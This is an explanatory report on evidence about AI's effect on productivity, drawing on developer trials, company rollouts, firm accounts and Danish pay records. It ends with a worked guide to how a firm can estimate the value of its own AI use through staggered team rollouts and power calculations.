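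Each programmer did some tasks with AI and some without, so differences in skill between people mattered less. The programmers also defined each task before the coin toss, so they could not make AI look productive by splitting the same work into more pieces. The researchers measured the effect as:

change in time = (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI) − 1

Across 246 tasks, the programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

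Screen recordings show that when programmers used AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output. They accepted less than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years and had knowledge of them that the AI lacked.

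The trial did not establish why work felt faster with AI. Some programmers said that using it took less effort, and they may have mistaken this for saving time.

Measuring productivity by lines of code would have hidden the slowdown. On tasks where they could use AI, the programmers wrote 47% more lines for each hour they had expected the task to take. The tasks took 19% longer, so they wrote roughly 24% more lines per hour worked (1.47 ÷ 1.19 = 1.24).

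The slowdown occurred with early-2025 tools on large projects that the programmers knew unusually well. Becker and colleagues contrast it with an earlier trial in which programmers using Copilot wrote a basic web server 56% faster. A simple, common task like that suits AI far better. Tools have improved greatly since, so the slowdown is a poor guide to how agents perform now. The gap between how fast programmers felt they worked and how fast they did is more likely to last, because it comes from how people judge their own time.

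Programmers and researchers now report much larger gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. According to Angels Den, a network for start-up investors, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but creating only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and they were probably more interested in AI than the rest.

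Gains in speed and value can differ because AI changes which tasks people take on. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a data dashboard in one hour instead of ten, a tenfold gain in speed. If the dashboard is worth only as much as two hours of the researcher's usual work, the gain in value is twofold. A manager who multiplied the researcher's salary by ten to estimate the benefit would overstate it fivefold.

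### When workers refuse to go without AI

METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but by February 2026 its researchers no longer trusted the results (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, 2026). Two groups of programmers took less time with AI on average, but both intervals include zero. Ten programmers from the first trial took 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Another 47 programmers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

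The main problem was that more programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One did none of the tasks assigned by coin toss to be done without it.

For example, a programmer might have ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI halves the time on three of them and saves 10% on the other seven, an average saving of 22%. If the programmer keeps the three tasks where AI helps most out of the trial, the researchers measure a saving of only 10%.

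METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made programmers less willing to work without AI. Some programmers could not say how long a task had taken because they worked on something else while an agent was running. If someone finishes two tasks in the same hour and records an hour for each, the time saved does not appear in the data.

METR therefore thinks the true saving is probably larger than its estimates, but it cannot say by how much. Microsoft had run into an early form of the problem in April 2023, when its Copilot trial ended early because developers in the control group wanted the tool.

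METR (2026) has considered several other designs, including shorter trials with higher pay. It could also assign each person to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. This would stop people from holding back only the tasks that suit AI, but even more people might refuse to join. Or it could give everyone the same task, which would prevent people from choosing tasks but make the work less like their real jobs.

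### Evidence on current agents

Researchers can avoid refusals by giving everyone AI and randomising the model. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, randomly assigned participants to work with Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. They had eight hours to make a program for training an AI model run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so it was about 1.8 times as fast.

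This is an estimate of what a better model adds, which a firm needs to know when deciding whether to pay for an upgrade. It does not measure what AI adds compared with no AI. The pilot also covered only one task, which had a clear numerical goal, and few office tasks have one.

Evidence on whether agents beat older tools comes mostly from company rollouts. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft, where the researchers work, between January and April 2026. Engineers who adopted Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI completed about 24% more pull requests than the researchers estimate they would have otherwise, and the increase lasted all four months. These engineers already had older versions of Copilot, so the 24% is on top of whatever those tools had added.

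The engineers chose whether to use the agents, so those who did may already have differed from those who didn't. Engineers who, before the rollout, had created at least two pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying Copilot CLI than those who had created none. Randomised field trials of AI coding tools avoid this problem, but their results conflict. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite some that found no significant change in completed pull requests and one that found a significant rise.

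Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, estimated a similar increase across 718 firms, using records up to March 2026 from Jellyfish, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams. They compared firms that adopted AI early with firms that adopted it later or not at all. Coding agents raised pull requests by 23%, while older coding assistants raised them by a statistically insignificant 5%. The 23% is an average over everyone at the firms that adopted agents, including people who did not use them, so the gain among users was probably higher.

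### From a faster task to a more productive firm

A saving on one task cannot free more of the week than the task takes up:

share of the week freed = task's share of the week × saving on the task

If AI saves 20% of the time on a task that fills 30% of the week, it frees 6% of the week at most. In a 40-hour week, the worker spends 12 hours on the task and saves 2.4. Even an AI that did the whole task instantly would free only 30% of the week.

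The firm may get less than that. If the 20% excludes time spent checking the AI's work, and checking takes 48 minutes a week, the worker saves 1.6 hours rather than 2.4. If the worker spends half of that time on more work, the firm gains 0.8 hours, or 2% of a 40-hour week. In the office trial, the licences freed 1.3 hours a week, or about 3%.

Extra output at one stage may also get stuck at the next. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Developers who used every generation of tools, including agents that work alone, produced much more at the start of the process than at the end:

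| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The developers chose when to adopt the tools, so other causes, such as a busy new project, may explain some of the increase. But a busy project would not obviously explain why lines of code rose 17-fold and releases only 30%. The researchers say releases rose less because people still have to review the code, combine it with other work and decide what to release.

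They estimate how easily AI output can replace human effort at each stage, a quantity that economists call the elasticity of substitution. At zero, the two are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. The estimate is 0.25, which is close to that. If code and human effort start at 1 and count equally, output at one stage is:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

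The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity (1 − 1 ÷ 0.25). Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Multiplying the code by ten raises output by 26%, and unlimited code would hardly raise it further. The equal weights are only an illustration, but output has a limit with any weights as long as people contribute something. To exceed that limit, the firm has to speed up the human part of the work.

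Chen and Stratton found such a bottleneck inside firms. After firms adopted agents, code reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of submissions needed changes. Engineers did not complete significantly more work items, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. The researchers found no sign that each item had become bigger.

Chen and Stratton also found no significant change in overall employment after firms adopted agents, and could rule out a fall of more than 2.9%. A firm that neither produces more nor employs fewer people has to get its return some other way, for example from better products.

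Quality can also fall when workers use AI. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, reports data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers up to May 2026. Individual developers were still producing more with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster than output. Faros sells tools that help firms find such problems, so it benefits when they look serious. If the pattern is right, part of the time that programmers save is later spent on repairs, often by somebody else.

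Finally, customers have to want the extra output. Demirer and colleagues found that more new apps have appeared on the Apple and Google app stores since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. The study did not cover software that firms write for their own use, where one program may be worth a great deal even with only ten users.

### Redesigned work, colleagues and time

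Most of these trials gave people a tool and left their jobs as they were. Larger gains may come when a firm reorganises work around AI, and *Mapping AI into Production* tested this with 515 fast-growing start-ups. The researchers gave a randomly chosen group information about how other firms had reorganised around AI. Compared with the rest, those start-ups found 44% more uses for AI, mostly in product development and strategy. They also completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to gain paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue.

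The trial measured the value of knowing where to use AI, not the value of having it. The revenue gains were largest among the top 10% of start-ups, so the typical start-up gained less than the average suggests. A large insurer would also find it harder to reorganise than a start-up with a handful of staff. Still, this is better evidence of a gain for whole firms than any of the trials of individual workers, because the researchers measured revenue and randomly chose which start-ups got the information.

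Trials of individuals can also mismeasure AI's effect when one person's use of it affects a colleague. Suppose two programmers each finish ten tasks a week. One gets AI and finishes twelve, but the other has to review the extra code and finishes only nine. A trial that compares the two would show a gain of 33% (12 ÷ 9), although their combined output rose only 5%, from 20 tasks to 21. A trial can also understate the gain if people without AI benefit from documents or tools that colleagues made with it.

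Assigning whole teams instead of individuals reduces this problem, and Microsoft did so for 1,130 of the developers in its Copilot trial. But a trial with 200 teams has much less statistical power than one with 1,000 independent people. Effects can also spread beyond the team. *The Customer Is the Builder* cites research on open-source projects in which an AI assistant increased both contributions and the work of coordinating them.

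In the office trial, the median worker had only one close colleague with Copilot. Dillon et al. found no clear difference between workers with more such colleagues and those with fewer. But even in the group with more, only 37% of close colleagues had a licence on average, which may be too few for a team to change how it runs meetings.

None of the company trials kept a control group without the tool for more than eight months. That is long enough to learn a tool but not to retrain staff, change whom the firm hires or replace a company-wide system. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the support assistant helped agents learn, so some of its value may come after eight months. A trial lasting several years would need a control group willing to work without AI throughout, and METR struggled to find programmers who would do so for half their tasks.

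## Usage logs, company accounts and administrative data

AI use inside large firms has grown several-fold since mid-2025, but company accounts and government records show little clear gain in productivity so far. Among large US companies in the S&P 500, revenue per employee rose no faster at those that had adopted AI deeply. In Denmark, workers who used chatbots got no extra pay. Profit margins were much higher at deep adopters outside the technology sector, but that result is based on only 19 companies.

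These records cover thousands of firms over several years, and collecting them does not require anyone to give up AI. But the firms and workers chose whether to use AI, so other differences between users and non-users can distort any comparison of the two. Measured gains also tend to shrink as studies get closer to everyday work. *AI and jobs* reports gains of 20–60% in controlled trials, 15–30% in field experiments, and generally less in natural experiments, where researchers study a rollout they did not design.

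### What OpenAI's logs record

Usage logs record who used a tool, how often and for what. Chatterji and colleagues, who worked for OpenAI or were paid by it, analysed its ChatGPT Enterprise logs from January 2024 to March 2026. They included only a random sample of the US public companies that were OpenAI customers, to avoid revealing commercially sensitive information.

ChatGPT Enterprise customers generated seven times as many tokens in March 2026 as in June 2025. Those that were already customers in June 2025 generated nearly four times as many, so they accounted for almost half of the growth, and new customers accounted for the rest.

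Use accelerated in early 2026 among both old and new customers, which suggests that the cause was something that affected all of them, such as a better product, rather than experience with the tool. Tokens are an imperfect measure of use, since a model that writes longer answers raises the token count even if employees' requests don't change.

In one study, companies in the top 5% of their industry by revenue were 11.3 percentage points more likely than others to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise in a given year, but larger adopters used it less per employee. Companies counted as non-adopters may have used Anthropic's models or Microsoft's Copilot, so the comparison measures adoption of ChatGPT Enterprise rather than AI use in general.

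Use was uneven within firms too. At the average firm, six months after adoption, managers and directors made up 24% of weekly users and early-career workers 7%. But the early-career users sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm. The researchers did not know how many people each firm employed in each role, so they could not tell whether managers were more likely than early-career workers to use the tool.

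More than half of users wrote documentation or other technical text in a given week, and nearly half did technical digital work. The logs don't record what became of this work, and message counts don't measure its value, because a junior analyst might send 40 messages to polish a report that nobody reads and a lawyer might keep the firm out of a bad contract by asking one question.

Chatterji and colleagues warn that rapid adoption should "not be equated with immediate productivity transformation". In their data, the companies that used ChatGPT most per employee also tended to have higher revenue per employee, but the link was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for size, industry and assets.

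### Scoring adoption from annual reports

Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, looked for effects of AI in company accounts from 2016 to 2025. They measured adoption from each company's 10-K, the annual report that US public companies file with the securities regulator. The law prohibits materially false statements in these reports, so they should contain less hype than press releases.

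The researchers extracted the paragraphs that mention AI and had an OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, score each company for each year:

| Score | Stage | What the annual report shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No mention | No current use of AI |
| 2 | Exploration | Early efforts, with no clear use in products or operations |
| 3 | Pilot | AI in specific products or processes |
| 4 | Used in production | AI in production, with an expected financial result |
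| 5 | Deep integration | AI at the core of strategy and across the business |

For 2024, for example, FedEx scored 4 and Meta scored 5. The share of companies with the top score has risen quickly, but half of all technology companies now have it and few others do:

| Companies | Deep integration in 2022 | Deep integration in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 13.5% | 50.0% |
| Finance | 0% | 3.8% |
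| All other industries | 1.0% | 5.7% |
| Whole sample | 3.1% | 11.4% |

A company can score high without using generative AI in its own work. Nvidia, which sells the chips that others use for AI, has scored 5 every year since 2016, long before ChatGPT was released.

Some of the scores are also hard to believe. Tyson Foods, a meat producer, scored 4 for 2023 and 1 for 2024. It probably changed what it wrote about AI rather than abandoning the technology within a year. Apple scored 1 in all ten years, although it has announced its own AI features. The paper scores Best Buy 2 for 2024 in its list of examples but 1 for the same year in its full list of companies.

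Yu and colleagues compared their average scores for each industry with other sources and found a correlation of 0.76 with the Census Bureau's survey and 0.87 with Ramp's 2025 data, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is good evidence that the scores rank industries sensibly, but it does not show that they track changes at a single company from year to year, which the study's main results depend on.

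### Comparing each company with itself

Yu and colleagues used a regression with firm fixed effects, which compares each company with itself over time. With two groups of companies, this is a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change among adopters with the change among non-adopters over the same years.

Suppose one company's revenue per employee rises from $500,000 to $560,000 after it adopts AI, an increase of 12%. Another company without AI goes from $300,000 to $330,000, an increase of 10%. The adopter was 67% ahead at the start and is 70% ahead at the end. The regression excludes that lasting difference and links AI with a gain of two percentage points.

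Fixed effects remove the influence of anything about a company that stays the same, such as its location or industry, but not of things that change at about the same time as AI use. If a new chief executive introduces AI and also closes the least productive factories, the estimated effect of AI will include the effect of the closures.

The table gives the results for companies outside technology, relative to having no AI. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the paper's standard errors.

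| Stage | Revenue per employee | Profit margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | −4% (−7% to −1%) | −1.7 (−4.8 to +1.4) |
| Pilot | −4% (−6% to −2%) | −2.7 (−5.2 to −0.2) |
| Used in production | −1% (−6% to +4%) | +2.4 (−3.1 to +7.9) |
| Deep integration | 0% (−7% to +8%) | +12.6 (+4.4 to +20.8) |

Yu and colleagues conclude that AI adoption has no significant association with revenue per employee. That holds for deep integration, but the interval is wide enough to easily include a gain of 2% or 3%, though a 10% gain is unlikely. Answers from finance executives surveyed in late 2025 implied a gain of about 0.6%, which would be too small to distinguish from zero in this study.

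Errors in the scores can also make a real effect look smaller. Suppose AI raises revenue per employee by 4% at every company that uses it. If 75% of the companies scored as adopters use it, and so do 25% of those scored as non-adopters, the average gains are 3% and 1%. The study would then find an effect of about 2%, the difference between the two groups, which is half the true effect.

Outsourcing can also distort revenue per employee. A company that moves its call centre to a contractor has fewer employees and the same revenue, so it looks more productive even if the work takes just as many people.

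Revenue per employee was about 4% lower at the exploration and pilot stages, a statistically significant difference. Training and reorganisation may have taken up employees' time. Yu and colleagues also suggest that companies may have turned to AI because their employees were already less productive.

### Higher profits and market values

The profit results are much more favourable to AI. Deep integration was associated with a profit margin 12.6 percentage points higher outside technology and about 5 points higher within it. Comparing companies only with others in the same sector and year removes the effect of sector-wide shocks, such as a swing in the oil price. This raised the estimate outside technology to 15 points and lowered the one within it to 2.6, and both remained statistically significant.

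A gain of 12.6 points would roughly double profits, since the average profit margin in the sample was about 12%. A typical company without AI had revenue of about $560,000 per employee, so AI would have to add about $71,000 of profit per employee every year. With no increase in revenue per employee, nearly all of that would have to come from lower costs.

The estimate is based on only 19 companies, so a few unusually good years could account for much of it. Yu and colleagues also note that the companies with the most to gain may have adopted AI most aggressively, in which case other companies should expect less. Profitable companies can also more easily afford to experiment. Those 19 companies are worth studying closely, but the estimate is not a sound basis for other firms' budgets.

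Investors also seem to value AI adoption, at least in technology, though they may have been rewarding the whole sector rather than the companies that used AI most. Yu and colleagues found that technology companies' ratio of market value to the book value of their assets was about 15% higher at the deepest level of adoption than at the lowest. Most of the difference disappeared when they compared companies within the same sector and year.

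The randomised trial with start-ups, which found 1.9 times as much revenue, remains better evidence of a gain for whole firms.

### Ramp's fast-growing AI buyers

Ramp reported a difference almost as large without an experiment. Between November 2022 and December 2025, revenue more than doubled for the top quarter of its customers by AI spending and grew by 15% for those that spent nothing on AI. That is 25% a year or more for the heavy spenders and less than 5% for those that spent nothing. Ramp published no sample size or method with the comparison.

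If AI caused the whole difference, it raised the heavy spenders' revenue by at least 74% (2 ÷ 1.15 = 1.74). Selection more likely explains most of it, because growth can just as easily lead firms to spend more on AI.

Two firms with 100 employees each might both pay $20 per employee per month for AI. One launches a successful product, doubles its revenue and hires another 100 people. Its AI bill doubles to $4,000 a month, while the other firm's stays at $2,000. A ranking by total AI spending would then put the growing firm first, even if AI helped neither firm. Ranking by spending per employee would avoid this particular problem, but Ramp does not say whether it ranked customers that way or by total spending, or when it measured the spending.

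It would not remove the effect of outside money. Most of the heaviest AI buyers in Ramp's data are venture-backed companies, and a start-up that has just raised $50 million can hire salespeople and buy AI in the same month. Some of these firms also sell AI products and buy tokens to run them, so their AI spending rises because their sales do.

Ramp adds that the two groups grew at similar rates before ChatGPT was released in 2022, which makes it unlikely that the heavy spenders had always grown by 25% a year.

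Similar growth in the past does not rule out a cause that appeared later, such as a funding round in 2023, a new product or the surge in demand for anything related to AI. If Ramp sorted firms by what they spent in 2025, that would be another problem, because it would pick out firms that had already grown.

Firms can also differ in ways that past growth does not reveal. Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, studied US job advertisements and found that firms pushed into remote work during the pandemic later sought more staff with generative AI skills. A 10 percentage point increase in the share of remote jobs in 2021–2022 raised the share of advertisements mentioning generative AI by 0.4 percentage points in 2023–2024. Remote work had led these firms to hire more technical and managerial staff, who could have helped them grow after 2022 with or without AI.

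Ramp could make a much better comparison with the same data. It could rank firms by their AI spending per employee in early 2023, match them by age, industry and funding, and then follow their revenue.

### Pay and hours in Denmark

Researchers can use government records to check what workers say about AI. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard worked with Statistics Denmark to survey people in 11 occupations that chatbots could affect most, including accountants, software developers, office clerks and teachers. About 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces responded in late 2024. The researchers linked the answers to monthly records of pay, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

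Chatbots were already common. Where the employer did nothing to promote them, 41% of workers had used one at work and 7% used one daily. The shares were 93% and 28% where the employer encouraged their use, supplied a company chatbot and offered training, and 19% of workers there said they saved more than an hour a day.

The average saving was much smaller. An earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), put it at 3% of working time, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week. The trial of Microsoft's Copilot in large firms found that a licence saved almost the same amount of time.

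Humlum and Vestergaard found no difference between chatbot users and similar workers who didn't use chatbots in how their pay had changed since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. They could rule out an average effect on pay or hours of more than 2%. Chatbot users earned more, by about 9% if their employer encouraged use and 4% if it did not, but the records show that they had also earned more before ChatGPT.

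The result was the same for daily chatbot users and for people who reported large time savings. It also held for software developers and marketing staff, whose employers can adjust individual pay more freely than schools can adjust teachers'. The study should have detected a pay rise equal to the full 3% time saving, but it could have missed a rise of 1.5%, half the saving.

In Denmark, total employment and wage bills changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not. Employment of early-career workers in the exposed occupations fell, but workplaces that had adopted chatbots did not drive the decline. By contrast, *AI and jobs* reports that American companies adopting AI cut their hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds by 13%.

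Employers may have gained from AI even though pay did not change, because a firm keeps the value of any extra output a worker produces for the same wage. With no change in the wage bill, any gain has to come from more or better output, or from savings on something other than staff. Humlum and Vestergaard could not test for such gains because their data on firms' revenue end in 2022.

In the survey, 85% of chatbot users said they put the time they saved into other tasks, about 30% said they spent more time on the task where they had saved it, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks. Some of the other tasks existed only because of AI. Of the new AI-related tasks workers described, about 35% involved checking AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and another 26% involved fitting AI into the workplace. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% had extra work, mostly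 because their students used AI.

The 2026 version of the study also found one change in the official records. Chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation since ChatGPT's release, and the earnings of users who did grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. Chatbots may have helped them do work for which they lacked experience. But people often change occupation for higher pay, so much of the 12 points may be unrelated to AI. Too few users changed occupation to raise the average pay of chatbot users.

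All of this predates the agents that firms now use, which could affect pay and employment quite differently.

### The productivity J-curve

Economists who expect larger gains later often point to the productivity J-curve, which Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described in 2021. When a firm adopts a major new technology, its employees spend time on training, new procedures and reorganisation. This work creates something of lasting value, but the accounts record only its cost. Measured productivity therefore falls at first and rises later, in the shape of a J.

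A hypothetical firm has 100 employees, who each produce $100,000 of output a year. In the first year of its AI project, the equivalent of five employees work on training and new procedures instead of serving customers. This number falls to three in the second year and zero in the third. The project raises the output of each employee serving customers to $104,000 in the second year and $108,000 in the third.

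| Year | Revenue | Revenue per employee | Value of unrecorded work | Revenue plus unrecorded work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $10.00 million | $100,000 | $0 | $10.00 million |
| 1 | $9.50 million | $95,000 | $0.50 million | $10.00 million |
| 2 | $10.09 million | $100,900 | $0.31 million | $10.40 million |
| 3 | $10.80 million | $108,000 | $0 | $10.80 million |

In the first year employees produce as much as before, but productivity appears to fall by 5% because part of their output is an asset that the accounts leave out. By the third year the firm is using that asset without building more of it, so productivity appears to rise faster than it really does. A researcher who studied only the first two years would conclude that AI had achieved almost nothing.

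Some of the evidence fits this pattern. In the S&P 500 study, companies outside technology had lower revenue per employee and lower margins in the early stages of adoption. Deep adopters had higher margins, but revenue per employee only returned to its starting point. The early dip in margins was not statistically significant when Yu and colleagues compared companies within the same sector and year. In Denmark, the new work of checking AI and fitting it into the workplace is the kind of effort the theory describes.

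Soto and colleagues note that measured gains from earlier general-purpose technologies, those used across the whole economy, came years after the investment. A similar delay is plausible for AI, but this argument is easy to misuse because a supporter can answer any disappointing result by saying that it is too early to tell.

The theory is more useful if its supporters say in advance what would prove it wrong. One test is whether the hidden investment is large enough. For it to explain a 5% fall in productivity, employees must have spent about 5% of their time on training and reorganisation. If time records show only 1%, something else caused most of the fall.

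If the J-curve explains the missing gains, firms that retrained staff and reorganised in 2023 should see gains before firms that started in 2026. It would be a poor explanation if the early group were still no more productive than similar firms by 2028. It would also lose support if firms that only bought licences did just as well as firms that reorganised.

Soto and colleagues suggest tracking whether productivity grows faster in the industries most exposed to AI, such as finance and information, than in the least exposed, such as construction. Productivity does appear to grow faster in the more exposed industries, but the trends have stayed fairly steady over time, so there is no clear sign yet of an upturn from AI.

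Danish data could provide a stronger test. Humlum and Vestergaard know which workplaces had encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained staff to use them by late 2024. Once the official data on firms' revenue extend beyond 2022, researchers could check whether productivity at those firms fell and then rose above that of similar firms.

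## How one firm can work out what its AI use is worth

A firm can estimate what its AI use is worth by comparing its own teams, without waiting for better national statistics. It first lists everything it spends on AI and chooses an outcome it already values. It then records that outcome before introducing the AI tool, gives the tool to some teams earlier than others, and converts the difference between the teams' results into money. The estimate can change from a profit to a loss depending on two numbers that firms often guess: how many hours the tool saves and how much of that time goes into useful work.

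### What to count and what to measure

An invented firm with 1,000 office staff gives everyone an AI assistant. The licences cost $300,000 a year, about a third of what the firm spends on AI:

| Cost in one year | Amount |
|---|---|
| AI licences, at $25 per person per month | $300,000 |
| Price rises for AI features in existing software, at $5 per person per month | $60,000 |
| Tokens and other usage charges | $140,000 |
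| Integration and security work, $450,000 spread over three years | $150,000 |
| Training, two hours per person at $60 an hour | $120,000 |
| Administration and measurement | $90,000 |
| Total | $860,000 |

The firm would still pay the $60,000 for features in existing software if everyone stopped using AI. That cost belongs in the total, but it shouldn't affect the decision to keep or cancel the assistant.

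Staff also spend time checking what the AI produces. The firm can count those hours as a cost or subtract them from the hours saved, but doing both would count them twice. The savings below are net of checking time. The firm has to measure this time in each kind of job, because it varies from person to person. A study of AI transcription by the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, found significant differences in how long public-sector staff spent checking transcripts, according to Global Government Forum's *Measuring up*.

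The best outcome to measure is usually one that managers tracked before anyone proposed buying AI, such as customer problems solved without a second call, invoices paid correctly or bids won. The firm already has past figures for it, and nobody chose it to make AI look good. The firm also needs a measure of quality, since a support team can close more cases by handling them badly.

The baseline should cover several months before the rollout, so that a busy season doesn't look like an effect of AI. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, also advises evaluators to document how people worked before they had the tool, since staff without the new assistant may already use a free chatbot. Comparing against them would show what the paid tool adds to the free one, which is less than the value of AI as a whole.

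### From hours to money

For a tool that saves time, the calculation is:

net value = staff × active share × net hours saved × hourly cost × share of freed time put to valued use − costs

In the invented firm, 60% of the 1,000 staff use the assistant actively. Each active user saves 1.5 hours a week after checking and works 46 weeks a year. An hour of staff time costs $60, and half of the freed time goes into work the firm values:

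1,000 × 0.6 × 1.5 × 46 × $60 × 0.5 = $1,242,000

After costs of $860,000, the net value is about $380,000. Small changes in the assumptions can remove it:

| Assumption | Benefit | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $1,242,000 | +$382,000 |
| 35% of freed time reused | $869,000 | +$9,000 |
| 30% of freed time reused | $745,000 | −$115,000 |
| Staff overstate hours twofold, so the true saving is 0.75 hours | $621,000 | −$239,000 |

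If staff overstate their savings twofold, the firm breaks even only when 69% of the freed time goes into valued work.

The share of time reused is the hardest number to find. The National Audit Office, the UK's independent public spending watchdog, warns in its *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) that a few minutes saved on each of many tasks rarely add up to a usable block of time. It also mentions approvals as a bottleneck. A firm could interview a sample of staff about what they did with the saved time, or look for work that would otherwise have gone undone.

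The active share and the hours saved have to refer to the same group of people. If the 1.5 hours came from people who use the assistant every day, and only 30% of staff do that, multiplying by a 60% active share would double the estimated benefit.

The $60 is also a valuation rather than cash, because the firm pays the same salaries whether or not anyone saves an hour. The firm gains cash when it avoids a hire, cuts overtime, ends a contract or sells more. A finance department can ask which budget will shrink or which revenue will grow. It should count the avoided hire or the saved hours that made the hire unnecessary, but not both.

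A firm that measures output directly doesn't have to guess how much of the saved time staff put to use, because unused time produces no output. The 1,000 employees cost $110.4 million a year at 40 hours a week. The $1,242,000 benefit is 1.1% of that, and the assistant's costs are 0.8%. A true 0.8% rise in output would cover those costs, provided the extra output is worth what the firm normally pays to produce it. If staff are still learning and reorganising, as in the productivity J-curve, the first year's results may understate the later gain.

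### Rolling out by team

The UK government's guidance points out that an organisation controls exactly who can use a digital tool and when, which makes experiments easier than with, say, a new building. The organisation can randomise who gets access, when they get it, or who receives training and encouragement to use it.

Randomising when each team gets the tool suits most firms, because every team gets it eventually and few managers will object to waiting three months. The firm draws lots to decide which teams start first, because managers would probably choose the most enthusiastic ones.

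The figures in this invented example are cases closed per employee per week. The first wave gets the assistant at the start of the second quarter, the second wave at the start of the third, and the third wave at the start of the fourth.

| Quarter | First wave | Second wave | Third wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 48 | 52 |
| 2 | 54 with AI | 50 | 54 |
| 3 | 56 with AI | 53 with AI | 55 |

By the second quarter, the first wave had improved by four cases and the waiting teams by two, so the estimated gain from AI is two cases. By the third quarter, the first wave was up six, the second up five and the third, still without AI, up three, so the estimated gain is three cases for the first wave and two for the second. AI's effect on the first wave seems to have grown with practice. A manager who compared the first wave only with its own earlier results would credit AI with all six cases, even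 though the third wave improved by three without it.

The analyst should use only teams still waiting for AI as the comparison. Between the second and third quarters, the second wave gained three cases and the first wave gained two. Using the first wave as the comparison would give an effect of one case, half the true figure, because the first wave was still improving thanks to AI.

The average for each wave has to include people who never open the assistant. The analyst also has to allow for colleagues resembling one another. Ten people who share a manager and a workload provide less information than ten people from ten teams:

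people needed = people needed without teams × (1 + (team size − 1) × similarity within teams)

With teams of ten and a similarity of 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, the firm needs 45% more people.

When a vendor adds AI to software that everyone at a firm already has, as Google did with Gemini in Workspace, the firm may not be able to withhold it. But the firm can still choose at random which teams to train first. Those teams should use the AI features more, and if they also produce more, the difference comes from the training and the extra use it caused.

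### Why small pilots mislead

Workers differ far more from one another than AI is likely to change any of them, so a pilot has to be large to pick out the effect. The usual formula for two equal groups is:

people per group = 15.7 × (variation between workers ÷ gain to be detected)²

The 15.7 reflects two conventional choices. The trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of that size, which statisticians call its power. It should also have only a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. If output typically varies by 30% between workers (one standard deviation), the firm needs about this many people:

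| True gain in output | People per group |
|---|---|
| 15% | 63 |
| 10% | 141 |
| 5% | 565 |
| 3% | 1,570 |
| 1.1% | 11,200 |

A support centre that expects a 15% gain can run a useful trial with two groups of 63 people. The invented firm's gain is only 1.1% across all staff, so a useful trial there would need more than 22,000 people, and the firm employs 1,000.

A small pilot can greatly exaggerate the gain from AI. Suppose a department gives 20 people the assistant, compares them with 20 others, and the true gain is 3%. The standard error is about 9.5%, so only a measured gain of at least 19% would be statistically significant. Any pilot that finds a significant gain therefore overstates the true gain at least sixfold. Each pilot has about a 5% chance of doing this, so if ten departments run one, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them will have an exaggerated result to show the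 board.

A firm can measure fewer workers if it adjusts for each worker's past output. If output last year has a correlation of 0.8 with output this year, the adjustment removes 64% of the variation, and detecting a 3% gain takes about 565 people per group instead of 1,570. Even with this adjustment, a measured gain of 1.1% with 500 people in each group would have a 95% interval from about −1.1% to +3.3%. A firm of that size should report the range and concentrate its measurement on jobs where it expects a large effect.

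### Logins, tokens, lines and reported hours

Many firms measure how much their staff use AI instead of what it is worth, because the software counts use automatically. But a login shows only that someone opened the tool, not whether they use it to summarise one missed meeting a week or work with it all day. People may also want to keep a tool that they don't use often. In an Australian government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, 86% of participants wanted to keep it but only one in three used it daily, according to the government's *Evaluation findings*.

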